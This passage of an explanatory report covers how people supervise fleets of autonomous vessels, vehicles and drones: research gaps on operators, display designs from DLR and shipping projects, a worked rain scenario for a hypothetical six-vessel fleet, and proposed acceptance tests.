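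In a pool of operators, the person who answers is even less likely to know a vessel's recent history. Suppose two supervisors share six vessels, and whoever is free takes the next request. Under the same random pattern as before, the average wait is 34 seconds, compared with 91 seconds if each supervisor has her own three vessels. But if whoever answers needs an extra minute to understand an unfamiliar vessel, the advantage disappears. A pool therefore suits simple questions that anyone can answer from a picture, but a slowly developing thruster fault should stay with the supervisor who has been following it.

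Operators still need spare time when several of them share a pool of independent robots. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggested that these operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

The companies' letters describe several ways to give operators context and limit their workload. When a Motional vehicle needs help in an unusual pick-up area, it stops and sends information about the situation with a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. Zoox shows its operators what the vehicle detects, including sounds, and its planned actions. The company also tracks how busy operators are and can call in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last measure is particularly useful because it limits demand before a queue builds up.

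These are the companies' own accounts, and the letters contain no measurements of how well operators understand a situation when they answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. It is unclear whether missing context caused the error. The case shows that vehicles do not always reject bad advice, although all seven companies emphasise their vehicles' ability to do so.

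For the example fleet, a combination seems best. Software should rank the requests, and each request should open with the vessel's proposed action and a short replay of the last two minutes. A small overview should keep all the vessels visible, so the supervisor has some idea of the traffic and weather before a request arrives. She should also check every vessel at fixed intervals, because a fault like the Royal Majesty's would never produce a request.

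Checking each of six vessels for 30 seconds every 20 minutes would take 15% of a supervisor's time. To find out whether the checks are worth that time, designers could run simulated shifts with three, four and six vessels, with and without the checks, and include some faults that the software cannot detect. They should count how many of those faults supervisors find in time and how many ordinary requests supervisors answer late because they were busy checking.

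## Why research on operators remains thin

Psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise automation for more than forty years, so the common claim that research on operators of autonomous systems is thin is wrong if taken literally. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that few researchers have observed trained operators of current autonomous systems over real shifts. Studies of simulated shifts are also rare, though less so.

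### What the counts show

*Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few counts of the literature. It covers ten years of English-language studies in Scopus on military autonomous systems that explicitly involved people, of which 38 were selected. Twelve dated from 2012 to 2015, 13 from 2016 to 2018 and 13 from 2019 to 2022, so output stayed at three or four a year. Twenty-two studies concerned aircraft and five concerned ground vehicles. The text reports no studies of maritime vehicles, but the results table lists one.

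Even the count of 38 papers overstates the research on operators, because it includes engineering papers on topics such as recognising gestures or identifying objects in drone pictures. But Lee and colleagues may have missed relevant studies, because they searched only one database, looked only for military work and left out papers they could not obtain. Civilian shipping doesn't look much better studied, since Saghafian and colleagues found only eight papers that met the criteria for their 2025 maritime review.

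Heinrich and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the literature on human factors in satellite operations was limited, and turned to aviation, medicine and shipping for lessons. This was their judgement, as they did not count papers. They also cite work that partly contradicts the claim. Mizuno and colleagues studied the sleep of Japanese flight controllers for the International Space Station, who worked day, evening and night shifts, and found that the night shift caused the most trouble. In US Air Force research, 92% of Predator drone operators reported "moderate to total boredom". A RAND study examined stress and dissatisfaction among drone crews, although Heinrich and colleagues criticise it for barely covering boredom and omitting complacency.

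Researchers have asked crews working real shifts how they sleep and feel. They have published much less about what those crews notice and miss, and how their displays affect both.

The National Academies committee that Endsley chaired listed research needs for people working with AI. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) summarises the list and compares it with developers' concerns. According to this summary, the committee found that much was known about training teams of people but very little about training people to work with AI. Researchers had studied the effects of higher levels of automation, but not how people keep or regain situation awareness when they work with AI. The committee also called for ways to evaluate people and AI together, better ways for them to share tasks, and research on how to explain a system's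 behaviour without taking up too much of the operator's attention.

These needs are more about the kind of system than the setting, so they support the part of the claim about current systems better than the part about real shifts. Developers raised similar concerns. In a 25-minute workshop, 20 people working on digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports made 103 comments, which the researchers sorted into 13 topics. All 13 had a counterpart in the committee's report, but the matching was lenient. When keywords found no match, the researchers relied on interpretation and searched as far down as the descriptions of individual research objectives.

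The developers most often raised human-centred design, mainly how to present information without overwhelming the user. They also wanted to know what should happen when the system is wrong or stops working. The committee had paid more attention to detecting bias in AI and making it aware of its own limits. The participants were managers, engineers and other project staff, so even this effort to hear from practitioners was not designed to record what working pilots or controllers wanted.

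There is some field research on road vehicles. Shi and colleagues cite a field study from the German project Campus FreeCity on displays for centres that run automated fleets. Kuczma and colleagues compared earlier experiments on remote operation and found few user studies with real vehicles. Several of the real-vehicle projects they compared list no participants, and one had eight, none of whom controlled the vehicle.

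The most recent assessment covers AI systems in general. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) say that most research on overseeing AI consists of short laboratory studies outside people's everyday work. The two exceptions they name are a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who oversee software agents. In their own study, they followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations for three months.

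The table checks some of the closest studies against the three parts of the claim.

| Study | Trained operators? | Autonomous system in real use? | Real shifts or weeks of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, nuclear plant crews | Yes | No, simulator | No |
| Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators | Yes, as pilots | No, computer exercise | No |
| Kuczma and colleagues, remote driving | Mainly students | Real vehicle, but steered by people | No |
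| Mizuno and colleagues, flight controllers | Yes | No, a crewed space station | Yes |
| Faas and colleagues, university tutors | In their subject, but new to oversight | Yes, but software with no physical risk | Yes |

None of them meets all three conditions as they apply to a vehicle's control room. The claim holds for published research, but companies and armed forces may well have unpublished studies.

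### Few operators and closed doors

The simplest explanation is that there are few operators to study. Waymo has only about 70 remote agents on duty at a time, and Cook and Smallman had to design for users who did not exist yet. Faas and colleagues had eight participants because the lecture course they recruited from had no more tutors.

But scarcity has not prevented research on astronauts. Heinrich and colleagues report that space agencies and others have studied human factors in crewed missions exhaustively, although very few people have flown in space. Operators of uncrewed aircraft are not especially scarce either, since the US Defense Department had more than 11,000 such aircraft at the time of the review. A small workforce does limit the statistical conclusions researchers can draw. If a company employs 12 fleet supervisors, a researcher can follow all of them for months and learn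 a great deal about how they work, but cannot establish from so few people that the miss rate is below 5%.

Limited access to information better explains the lack of research. According to Heinrich and colleagues, the Air Force Research Laboratory publishes most of the human factors research on satellites and remotely piloted aircraft. Military review delays its reports, so they may be out of date when they appear, and security rules may block others. Outsiders can also struggle to tell which results concern remote operators, because the data identify people only by military unit. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and none of the seven that Senator Markey questioned had disclosed how often its vehicles need help.

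Secrecy can explain why outsiders see little research on operators, but it doesn't show whether anyone is doing that research. If the companies have thorough internal studies, publishing them would fix the problem. If they have none, someone would still have to do the research, even after the companies published their operating data.

Aviation has partly solved the problem of access. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects incident reports from pilots and others, which researchers have used to study boredom, complacency and mishaps with uncrewed aircraft. Oury and Ritter recommend that organisations with control rooms keep a similar record of accidents and near misses. People report only what they notice, so such a record would contain few of the faults that operators never saw, but it would cost much less than putting an observer in every control room.

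### Late money and temporary jobs

Satellite programmes often put their early money and effort into the spacecraft because, according to Heinrich and colleagues, it is complex and cannot be maintained in orbit. This is partly sensible, since engineers can still replace a bad screen on the ground after launch. But some decisions about the spacecraft, such as which sensors it carries, also determine what its operators can find out.

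Ground systems can receive substantial funding. Heinrich and colleagues report that a single US military satellite can cost more than $3 billion, and that developing, running and maintaining the ground systems can cost up to $6 billion. The two figures may come from different programmes, and the second covers far more than control rooms. Still, they suggest that the timing and use of the money are more of a problem than the amount.

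Oury and Ritter use examples to persuade managers to spend earlier. A launch system for Tomahawk missiles was cancelled because it did not meet its required response time, although people knew about the problem. Analyses of soldiers' tasks in several US Army projects saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Because these examples were selected, they do not show the average return on research into operators. Oury and Ritter note that defence companies increasingly employ specialists in user experience. Those specialists may improve products without publishing anything, in which case better funding would not add much to the literature.

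A sponsor also has less reason to study a job that it expects to abolish. Heinrich and colleagues describe the purpose of autonomy as removing the person from the system as long as everything goes to plan. Kuczma and colleagues call remote operation of vehicles "a critical bridge technology", which implies that the industry will eventually stop relying on it.

The evidence that sponsors reason this way is indirect, and some evidence points against it. Lee and colleagues found that most military strategies do not treat full automation as a current goal and retain human judgement in critical decisions. Kuczma and colleagues call remote operation a vital safety fallback, and a fallback may be needed for as long as the system operates. German law requires a technical supervisor. Even if the job disappears in 15 years, people will have to do it safely until then. But a three-year study has little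 commercial value to a developer who expects the job to disappear in two years, whether or not that forecast is right.

### Changing systems and borrowed participants

If a developer updates the software every six weeks, a researcher who follows the system's operators for a year will observe about nine versions. By the time the paper appears, the display it describes may no longer be in use.

This also causes difficulties for the people who certify such systems. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of US workshops, raise but leave open the questions of when an update means that the system, its operators or both need new certification, and when operators need retraining. They also describe a circular problem in which nobody can safely deploy autonomous systems at scale without assurance, but complete assurance requires deployment at scale. Research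 on operators faces the same difficulty, because a system has no experienced supervisors to observe until it has been running for some time.

Rapid change cannot fully explain why research on operators is thin. The literature on satellite operators is thin too, even though they may work with much the same machine for years because engineers cannot replace a satellite's hardware once it is in orbit. Some findings also outlast the software. A study of how supervisors respond when a vessel changes mode without a command would remain useful after a redesign, provided the researchers recorded which version each supervisor used and what the display showed at that moment. For software that learns, Topcu and colleagues recommend provisional verification followed by repeated checks on its assumptions. A company could apply the same idea to operators by repeating a small test after each major update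 instead of trying to finish one definitive study.

Students are easier to recruit than operators. Most of the transparency experiments in the 2022 review used students or other non-specialists, as did most of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis of automation. Heinrich and colleagues review work on complacency by Prinzel and colleagues, who acknowledged that further studies needed actual pilots, since pilots may differ from their participants in psychology or personality.

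Researchers study students partly because they have poor access to operators, but this also helps keep research on operators thin. A researcher can publish several student experiments in the time it takes to negotiate entry to one control room. Topcu and colleagues add that the field lacks testbeds and methods for measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together in settings as complex as real ones.

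Students are adequate participants for some studies, such as those testing whether grey letters are harder to notice than white ones, which require only normal eyesight. Professionals are needed where the result depends on what people already know, or on habits they have formed over months. The studies with professionals have given mixed results. Licensed nuclear crews benefited from transparent displays of single components but not from separate displays of a whole automated procedure, and Army aviators did worse with explanations. The professionals' expertise may account for these failures, but so may the tasks, which differed from those in the student experiments. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to give students and professionals the same task, which is hardly possible in a nuclear plant simulator.

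### Why rare failures need so many trials

The last proposed cause is that serious failures are rare. As with the requirement on mode changes, showing with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 5% of dangerous events takes 59 independent trials without a miss, and showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes 299. For small rates, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the rate, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

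The test would require 299 trials without a miss. With one event per person per 12-hour shift, that would take 3,588 hours and 299 supervisors, probably about as many remote agents as Waymo employs worldwide.

Waiting for real emergencies takes even longer. Suppose the example fleet needs a rescue once in 100 shifts. A control room with two shifts a day would have about seven rescues a year, so collecting 59 rescues would take about eight years, and collecting 299 would take about 41. Ten identical control rooms could collect 299 in about four years if their owners agreed to share data and the software stayed the same.

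Research usually compares displays instead of certifying one, but comparison is no easier. Suppose supervisors miss 5% of events with the old display and 1% with the new one. An experimenter needs roughly 280 trials with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Most of the experiments with professionals had a few dozen participants. If a study of that size found "no significant difference" in misses, it would provide almost no evidence about which display is safer.

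Measuring response times helps because every trial then provides information, even when the supervisor succeeds. If the new display shortens response times by half a standard deviation, about 64 trials with each display are enough to detect the difference. But the accidents come from the slowest responses, and a display can improve the average without changing the slowest 1%, for example if it helps people who are already looking at the screen but not those who have looked away.

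Simulators can also produce failures on demand, but, as with the mode changes, people who encounter ten faults in a shift start watching for more.

Cost need not prevent this research. If a supervisor and a simulator together cost $500 an hour (an invented figure), 3,588 hours would cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.1% of the price of a $3 billion satellite. The owner of six small survey vessels might never be able to afford that, but several such owners could share the cost if their control rooms were similar enough.

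The rarity of mishaps explains less of the research gap than it seems to. Heinrich and colleagues report that uncrewed aircraft have mishaps at 10 to 100 times the rate of crewed ones, yet crewed aviation has by far the larger literature. They attribute this to crewed aviation's volume of traffic and the number of passengers at risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration handles about 45,000 flights a day, so even very rare events add up, and established systems exist to report and investigate them. Fleets of uncrewed vessels lack that volume of traffic and, in most places, such reporting systems.

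Theory could reduce the need for trials if it predicted performance accurately enough, but it does not yet. Oury and Ritter ask how many alerts an operator can handle, and how fast, before performance declines. They can estimate the time for a single alert with the keystroke-level model, which adds up standard times for actions such as pressing a key. But they know of no tool that fully computes the upper limit, because it depends on many factors that nobody has equations for.

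The gap between the two is easy to see in the example fleet. If the model predicts that an alert takes 40 seconds to handle, a supervisor who did nothing else could handle at most 90 an hour. She would certainly fail well before that, since she also has to remember what she was doing, watch the other vessels and stay attentive until the end of the shift. Only a test with people can show whether she fails at 60 an hour or at 10. Oury and Ritter note that researchers have validated formulas for the general effect of fatigue, but they advise designers to examine these carefully before applying them to a particular job.

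### Three months with eight overseers

The October 2026 study by Faas and colleagues shows what can be learned from longer field work. Its eight tutors taught a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, they read anonymised records of the students' conversations with the assistant and wrote feedback on at least five a week, saying where it should have behaved differently.

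One researcher observed twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. In week 9, the researchers added five features to the review software, including one that let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length and another that let them share conversations with each other. That week the researchers also used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions, the only time during the study that the feedback affected the assistant.

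The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. They also disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor realised they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen can fix this, because somebody with authority has to decide on the standard first. Similarly, in the example fleet, a display can show a supervisor that a ferry will pass at 350 metres, but her employer has to decide that 500 is the minimum.

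Several findings depended on the length of the study and would not have emerged from an hour in a laboratory. Only one tutor's ratings of their own competence rose between weeks 5 and 9, although people usually feel more competent with practice. The tutors also mentioned the oversight task less and less in their meetings as the term went on. Before the researchers gave them a feature for sharing anonymised conversations, they had been doing so through private channels. This last finding is directly useful to designers, since workarounds show what the official display lacks.

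Using several methods also helped, because any one of them alone would have given a simpler and possibly wrong result. In the second workshop, tutors praised the sense of community the sharing feature had created, but in the questionnaires, all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made the tutors more aware of what had been missing.

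Ratings of competence rose for all but one tutor after the changes in week 9. The cause cannot be determined, because the new features, the change to the assistant and three more weeks of practice all happened at the same time, and there was no comparison group. The end of term also increased the tutors' other work, which may have affected how they rated the load. They used the new screen for only about three weeks.

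The study's most important limit is that it examined the quality of the work, which may affect performance over time, but did not measure how well the tutors caught the assistant's mistakes. The tutors also reviewed conversations after they had happened, as a small part of another job, without having to respond within seconds and with nobody in danger. Faas and colleagues expect live monitoring to go wrong differently, because attention drifts during long uneventful periods. Their methods would transfer to a control room better than their results would.

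### Whether the old findings are enough

Some of the evidence suggests instead that researchers already know most of what designers need, but designers do not use it. Heinrich and colleagues call for more research, but also conclude that organisations must implement the lessons they have instead of only acknowledging them. McDermott and colleagues found plenty of guidance that developers rarely used.

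The accidents fit this diagnosis well. On 25 June 2020, an MQ-9A Reaper drone crashed within a minute of take-off because its pilot meant to adjust the flaps but moved the lever that cut off the fuel. Heinrich and colleagues cite an analysis that blamed, among other things, the location and colour of the two levers. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis had already traced accidents in US bombers to confusion between the flap and landing-gear controls, and proposed giving them different shapes. Uber, similarly, relied on passive monitoring decades after experiments had shown how badly people do it, so both problems could have been foreseen without further research.

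New technology may not make much difference. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues conclude that many concerns about building AI assistants closely resemble those about ordinary human-machine interfaces. Human attention and memory have not changed since 1983, and a supervisor can overlook a mode change whether a simple rule or a neural network caused it.

But accident investigators look for causes they recognise, so their reports will tend to confirm existing knowledge. The older findings also support general design advice much better than numerical limits. The fleet's designers can learn from them to make mode changes conspicuous, limit false alarms and leave the supervisor some real decisions, but not at what false-alarm rate she will stop responding or how many vessels she can look after. The fan-out formula gives the same fleet a limit of six, four or three vessels, depending on which published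 correction the designers apply.

Evidence from control rooms could help decide between the two diagnoses. Researchers could compare rooms that have had a serious incident with similar rooms that have not. Analysts who did not know which rooms had had incidents would check each design against the guidance that existed when it was built. If 80% of the rooms with incidents broke the rules on showing modes and only 20% of the others did, the rules would look sound but neglected. If the figures were 80% and 75%, most rooms would be breaking the rules whether or not they had had an incident, so the violations would do little to explain the incidents.

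A second test would measure how well the old findings apply to fleet supervisors. Before a field study begins, specialists would use the existing literature to predict its results, such as the share of unannounced faults that supervisors will find in the first and eleventh hours of a shift. If most predictions for the eleventh hour came within a few percentage points of the result, further field studies would add little and the money should go into applying what is known. If the specialists all correctly predicted a decline but put its size anywhere between 5 and 50 percentage points, designers would need the field study to set a shift length or a fleet size. The disagreement over the fan-out formula suggests that the second outcome is more likely.

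## A concept display specified and tested

Designers who cannot wait for better field research can start from a display that others have designed and shown to pilots. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has spent several years working on displays for supervising multiple uncrewed aircraft at once.

### The DLR displays

The DLR design is a compromise between two older approaches. An ecological display shows how the parts of a system affect each other, but it crowds the screen. A "dark" display is easy to scan because it shows almost nothing until something goes wrong, but a pilot who gets a warning about the hydraulics may have to work out that the flaps will not move and that the landing will need a longer runway. Friedrich (2023) set out to combine the two in *Display Design to Support Efficient Search in Safety Risk Identification* by keeping the consequences of a fault in view and hiding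 the technical detail.

In a version for small drones flying over cities, the main screen is a grid of icons. Each column is an aircraft and each row is a function, such as range or the data link. An icon is grey when the function is normal and cyan when the aircraft is deliberately changing something, for example to fly round a prohibited area. Yellow means caution and flashing red means a warning. If a battery weakens, the icons for power, range and flight plan all change colour, so the operator can tell without reading a voltage that the aircraft will not finish its route. Clicking an icon shows the underlying measurements.

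Friedrich and Vollrath (2021), in *Human–Machine Interface Design for Monitoring Safety Risks*, tried this version on seven people, six of whom held a drone licence. After 45 minutes of explanation and practice, they examined three still scenes in which two of eight aircraft had an unusual event, and then watched a five-minute video. All seven identified every event, but one participant failed to find the cause of one event. The participants rated their awareness at 4.97 out of 6 and the ease of use at 5.12 out of 6.

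The study shows that people can read the icons when asked to look for problems, but not that they would notice a change in the ninth hour of a quiet shift. It also didn't compare the display with another, so it doesn't show that people would do better with this one.

An earlier DLR display had a more demanding trial. In *A Novel Human Machine Interface to Support Supervision and Guidance* (Friedrich and Lieb, 2019), pilots supervised between one and five simulated aircraft. Adding aircraft had no significant effect on reaction times, workload or situation awareness. This is encouraging for a fleet of six vessels, but the study may have had too few pilots to detect an effect.

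Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, apply the design to a fighter pilot who manages several drones with the help of planning software. They set three goals. The pilot should be able to spot trouble with the current plan while doing other things, understand proposed plans quickly enough to choose between them, and examine a plan in depth if there is time.

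The screen always shows the mission's expected success rate, how well the plan meets its objectives and how risky it is. Icons show the factors behind the last two figures, such as timing and the danger to the drones. The state of engines, hydraulics and weapons stays hidden until the pilot asks for it. If a missile system appears near the target, the screen shows two alternative plans next to the current one, with the same bars and icons for each.

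The percentages are hard to interpret. In one example, a plan has 60% compliance with its objectives, 80% risk and a 40% overall success rate. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall rate as the sum of the other two, which cannot be literally true of these numbers, and a pilot could not tell from the screen how they combine. Two plans could also score 40% for different reasons, one because it is dangerous and the other because it achieves little. A fleet supervisor would be better off with distances in metres and times in minutes.

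*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a workshop in which German Air Force pilots discussed a mock-up. They liked the layout but found the breakdown of risk too detailed. They wanted more information on the map, and a schematic map of the tasks instead of a written schedule. They also wanted to give the software standing instructions, such as keeping half the drones within a set distance of the fighter. A simulator test is still to come. The earlier DLR studies do not fill the gap, because they tested whether people could find a faulty aircraft, which is a different skill from choosing the better of two plans.

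### Concepts for ships

Published concepts for ships have had even less testing. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) presents a design for a control centre for ferries in Gothenburg. One of its two main screens shows the fleet and what needs attention first. The other shows the selected event, the software's recommendation and a few permitted commands, such as holding or stopping the ferry. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its overall logic understandable.

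*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) sketches a screen for an operator returning to the desk after an alarm interrupts a long idle period. The screen counts down to when the ship will act by itself, and shows the weather, the ship's analysis and alternatives the operator can choose with a click.

Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. According to Porathe's reconstruction from preliminary reports, automatic protection shut down the engines because of low oil, with no input from the crew on the timing. He suggests a "defer engine shutdown" button, with the oil pressure still displayed. The same reasoning applies to the example fleet, where a damaged thruster may be less serious than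 a vessel adrift in a shipping lane.

The best evidence from shipping concerns whether to give operators recommendations. Saghafian and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which 32 people handled handovers and takeovers of simulated vessels. They did worse when they supervised several vessels, had little time or had no decision support system. This supports including recommendations, but doesn't show how to lay them out.

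Braseth, Kaarstad and Høstmark (2023), in *Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships*, offer principles for the graphics, based partly on simulator studies and a workshop with experienced navigators. They conclude that further work should make the principles more specific to actual situations.

### A display for the example fleet

The example fleet and its display are hypothetical, and the display's numbers are invented. The display has two screens, one for the whole fleet and one for the vessel the supervisor has selected.

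The fleet screen has a small chart and a list with one row for each vessel, ordered by earliest deadline. A deadline is the last moment at which a command would still work. A vessel 20 minutes from trouble that takes 15 minutes to fix therefore ranks above one that is ten minutes from trouble but can stop in 40 seconds. If the software cannot calculate a vessel's deadline, perhaps because the data are too old, that vessel goes to the top until the operator has looked at it. Any vessel that the operator has not opened for 20 minutes also moves up, because the software may have missed a fault.

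If the list reorders itself and vessel 4 jumps to the top just as she reaches for vessel 2, she may select the wrong one. The rows therefore stay still for up to three seconds while the pointer is over them, and each command button includes the vessel's number, as in "Stop vessel 4". Ottesen, in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships*, describes how an operator can mistakenly apply what is true of one ship to another when several are in similar situations. The number on the button also guards against this mistake.

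The second screen shows the selected vessel's surroundings on a chart. Another ship appears as a solid symbol if its position is less than ten seconds old. Otherwise the symbol is hollow, with the age of the position beside it and a circle showing how far the ship could have moved since. Hatching covers the water where the vessel's sensors cannot currently detect a small boat, so that the supervisor does not assume it is empty.

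Four short lines beside the chart show the vessel's mode and goal, the reason for its current action, its next action and its known limits. Below them, the display lists the commands she can give now, who else can command the vessel, and what it will do if she does not answer.

Each alert has one of three priorities and includes a deadline and the response the supervisor should make. Messages that need no response go to the log. A vessel in good order appears in grey. MUNIN, an early research project on unmanned ships, proposed green flags for vessels in good order, but Ottesen objects that a bright colour attracts attention where none is needed.

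The log keeps a timeline of mode changes, alerts, commands and refusals for each vessel. At the end of a shift, it lists what is unfinished, such as degraded equipment, temporary limits and checks due soon. The incoming supervisor has to open and accept each item, and the outgoing supervisor keeps command of a vessel until then. Ottesen likewise recommends MUNIN's timelines of upcoming tasks to help a new operator get into the loop.

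The table links each element to a rule and gives a check that an engineer could carry out without recruiting any supervisors.

| Element | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| List ordered by deadline | Operators need enough time to respond (HSE) | The order matches deadlines worked out by hand for 20 recorded situations |
| Age of positions, and hatching | Report failure or degradation (2021 FAA draft) | Hatching appears within 10 seconds of a loss of radar range |
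| Mode and goal | Make the current mode highly salient and indicate changes (2021 FAA draft) | A new mode appears within one second, always in the same place |
| Reason and next action | Let users see what the system is doing, why, and what comes next (2021 FAA draft) | Both lines match the plan that the vessel is carrying out |
| Known limits | Inform the operator of capabilities and limitations (EU AI Act) | The line changes whenever a sensor or link degrades |
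| Alerts | Every alarm needs a defined response (HSE) | No alert lacks a response or a deadline |
| Commands | Provide override for critical controls (2021 FAA draft) | "Stop" takes one press from any view of the vessel |
| Authority and fallback | Leave the user in command (2003 FAA text), narrowed to prior approval | Every question states what happens without an answer |
| Handover log | Show what has changed since the operator last acknowledged it (from the Water Detection System) | Every unacknowledged change appears at handover |

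Some display elements do more than their rule requires. A one-line "radar degraded" message would satisfy the FAA draft, but the supervisor would still have to work out which water the vessel can no longer observe.

### Eight minutes in the rain

At 03:52, in the tenth hour of a night shift, heavy rain reaches vessel 4. The vessel is heading north at 5 knots towards three fishing boats lying almost still with their nets out, about 1,235 metres or eight minutes away. Only one of the boats broadcasts its position. The radar had detected the other two, but the rain has cut its range for small boats from 2,000 metres to 400. The supervisor is already busy with vessel 2.

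She has much less than eight minutes. The fleet must stay at least 500 metres from other boats, and vessel 4 will reach that limit in about 4 minutes and 46 seconds. It needs 40 seconds to stop, so she has to send a command by about 03:56.

| Time | What appears | What she should understand | How the design could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:51 | Vessel 2: "Buoy on survey line. Skip 200 m? Will hold position from 04:03 unless you answer." | Vessel 2 is safe and can wait 12 minutes | A direct question feels more urgent than it is |
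| 03:52 | A tone sounds and vessel 4 moves to the top in yellow: "Rain. Radar detects small boats at 400 m, minimum is 500 m. Act by 03:56." | Vessel 4 cannot keep its distance from small boats by itself | The software does not recognise the loss of range, so no alert appears |
| 03:53 | She selects vessel 4. The chart shows one solid symbol, two hollow ones a minute old, and hatching beyond 400 m. The planned track avoids the solid symbol but crosses the circle round a hollow one. | The plan ignores two boats that the radar has lost, and there may be others | Hollow symbols exist only for boats that the radar found before the rain |
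| 03:54 | "Will stop at 03:56 unless you choose": stop now, turn back along line 12, or continue | If she does nothing, the vessel will stop | She relies on the automatic stop without checking that it is safe there |
| 03:55 | She presses "Stop vessel 4". The display shows "sent", then "confirmed". | The vessel will come to rest about 720 m from the boats | She takes "sent" for "confirmed" and looks away too soon |
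| 03:56 | Vessel 2 returns to the top, with 7 minutes left and a replay of the three minutes since she left it | What has changed since she left it | The replay omits what she had already decided |
| 03:58 | Vessel 4: "Holding position in rain. Check by 04:18." The log adds an open item. | The boats are still there and the survey still has to continue | The item gets lost among others before the shift changes at 06:00 |

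Everything after 03:52 depends on the first alert. If it never appears, the supervisor is unlikely to work out from the chart that the radar has lost most of its range. Saghafian and colleagues summarise a survey in which Westin and Lundberg asked 69 Swedish maritime pilots about their experience with software that predicts a ship's course. The pilots used and valued the software but struggled to detect errors in its sensors.

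The software therefore needs an independent check. One fishing boat broadcasts its position, so if the radar shows nothing at that spot, the radar's range has probably dropped. The check works only when a broadcasting boat or a charted buoy is nearby.

The deadline may also be wrong, because the software calculates it only from boats it has on record. If an unrecorded boat were lying 550 metres ahead, vessel 4 would cross the 500-metre limit in about 20 seconds, before it could stop. The supervisor cannot prevent that, so the vessel still has to avoid a collision by itself once its radar finds the boat at 400 metres, just over two and a half minutes before impact.

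Choosing when to alert her is difficult for a similar reason. Rain matters only if small boats are nearby, and the radar can no longer show whether they are. If each vessel meets four showers in a shift and the software raises an alert every time, she gets 24 alerts, most of them probably over empty water. If the software waits for evidence of boats, it won't alert her to any that arrived after the rain began. A reasonable compromise is to alert her in known fishing grounds and elsewhere have vessels slow down and make a log entry. The same shower may also reach three vessels within minutes, so the display should combine their alerts into one, with a deadline for each vessel.

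Rain can also make the reason on the screen out of date. Porathe puts the weather on his alarm screen partly because the collision rules have a separate rule for restricted visibility. The usual rules about which ship gives way do not apply when ships cannot see each other, so the software has to recalculate the reason and the manoeuvre when visibility falls.

The supervisor may be too busy. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", which would give a ship's software an estimate of how quickly someone with a given workload can answer. If the estimate for vessel 4 were five minutes because she was busy with vessel 2, the software would have to stop vessel 4 at once instead of waiting until 03:56. MUNIN envisaged one operator for six ships only on the open ocean with very little traffic, and fewer ships per operator in complex waters. If supervisors keep failing this scenario, each may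 need fewer vessels, even if the fan-out formula allows more.

A team can look for failures like these before it builds anything. Hasbullah and Theotokatos combine an established hazard analysis called STPA with engineering models of the system to find where operators and interfaces in remote control centres could go wrong. In STPA, analysts take each command and ask what would happen if nobody gave it, or if someone gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong situation. For "Stop vessel 4", they might ask what happens if the vessel stops in the ferry lane, and could find that the automatic stop needs a different setting there.

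### Acceptance tests

The test should compare the new display with a plain one that has a chart of all six vessels and a list of alarms in order of arrival. Both should carry the same data, so the plain display would give the radar's current range as a number. Otherwise the test could not separate the effect of the layout from that of the extra information. The participants should be qualified mariners who have practised with both displays until they reach the same standard, and half should start with each display.

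| Measure | Procedure | Pass mark (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of mode changes | A vessel changes mode without a command | Correct vessel and mode within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases |
| Situation awareness | SAGAT questions at all three levels | 15 percentage points more correct answers than with the plain display on comprehension and projection, and no fewer on perception |
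| Time to a correct intervention | Time from the first sign of trouble to a command that resolves it | Before the deadline in at least 95% of cases, counting no response as a failure |
| Needless interventions | Count commands to vessels that would have coped alone | No more per shift than with the plain display |
| Workload | Questionnaire after busy and quiet periods | No higher than with the plain display in busy periods |

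For the rain scenario, an experimenter could blank the screens at 03:54 and ask where there might be a boat that vessel 4 cannot detect, and what vessel 2 will do at 04:03 if nobody answers. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, experimenters asked pilots where their drones were while the pilots controlled increasing numbers of them, and timed how long the pilots' gaze took to respond. That method would suit the fleet list because it measures how fast a supervisor can find a vessel, but it reveals little about whether she understands what the vessel is doing.

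The pass mark for interventions is based on meeting the deadline rather than on speed, because the fastest operators are not always the best. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also in the maritime review, one operator managed two vessels remotely. Experienced operators reported less workload but took longer, which the review attributes to caution. A test scored on speed would have penalized them for this. Performance was best at a medium workload, so a very low workload score in quiet periods would be a warning sign. Time of day also affected performance, so half of the test shifts should be at night.

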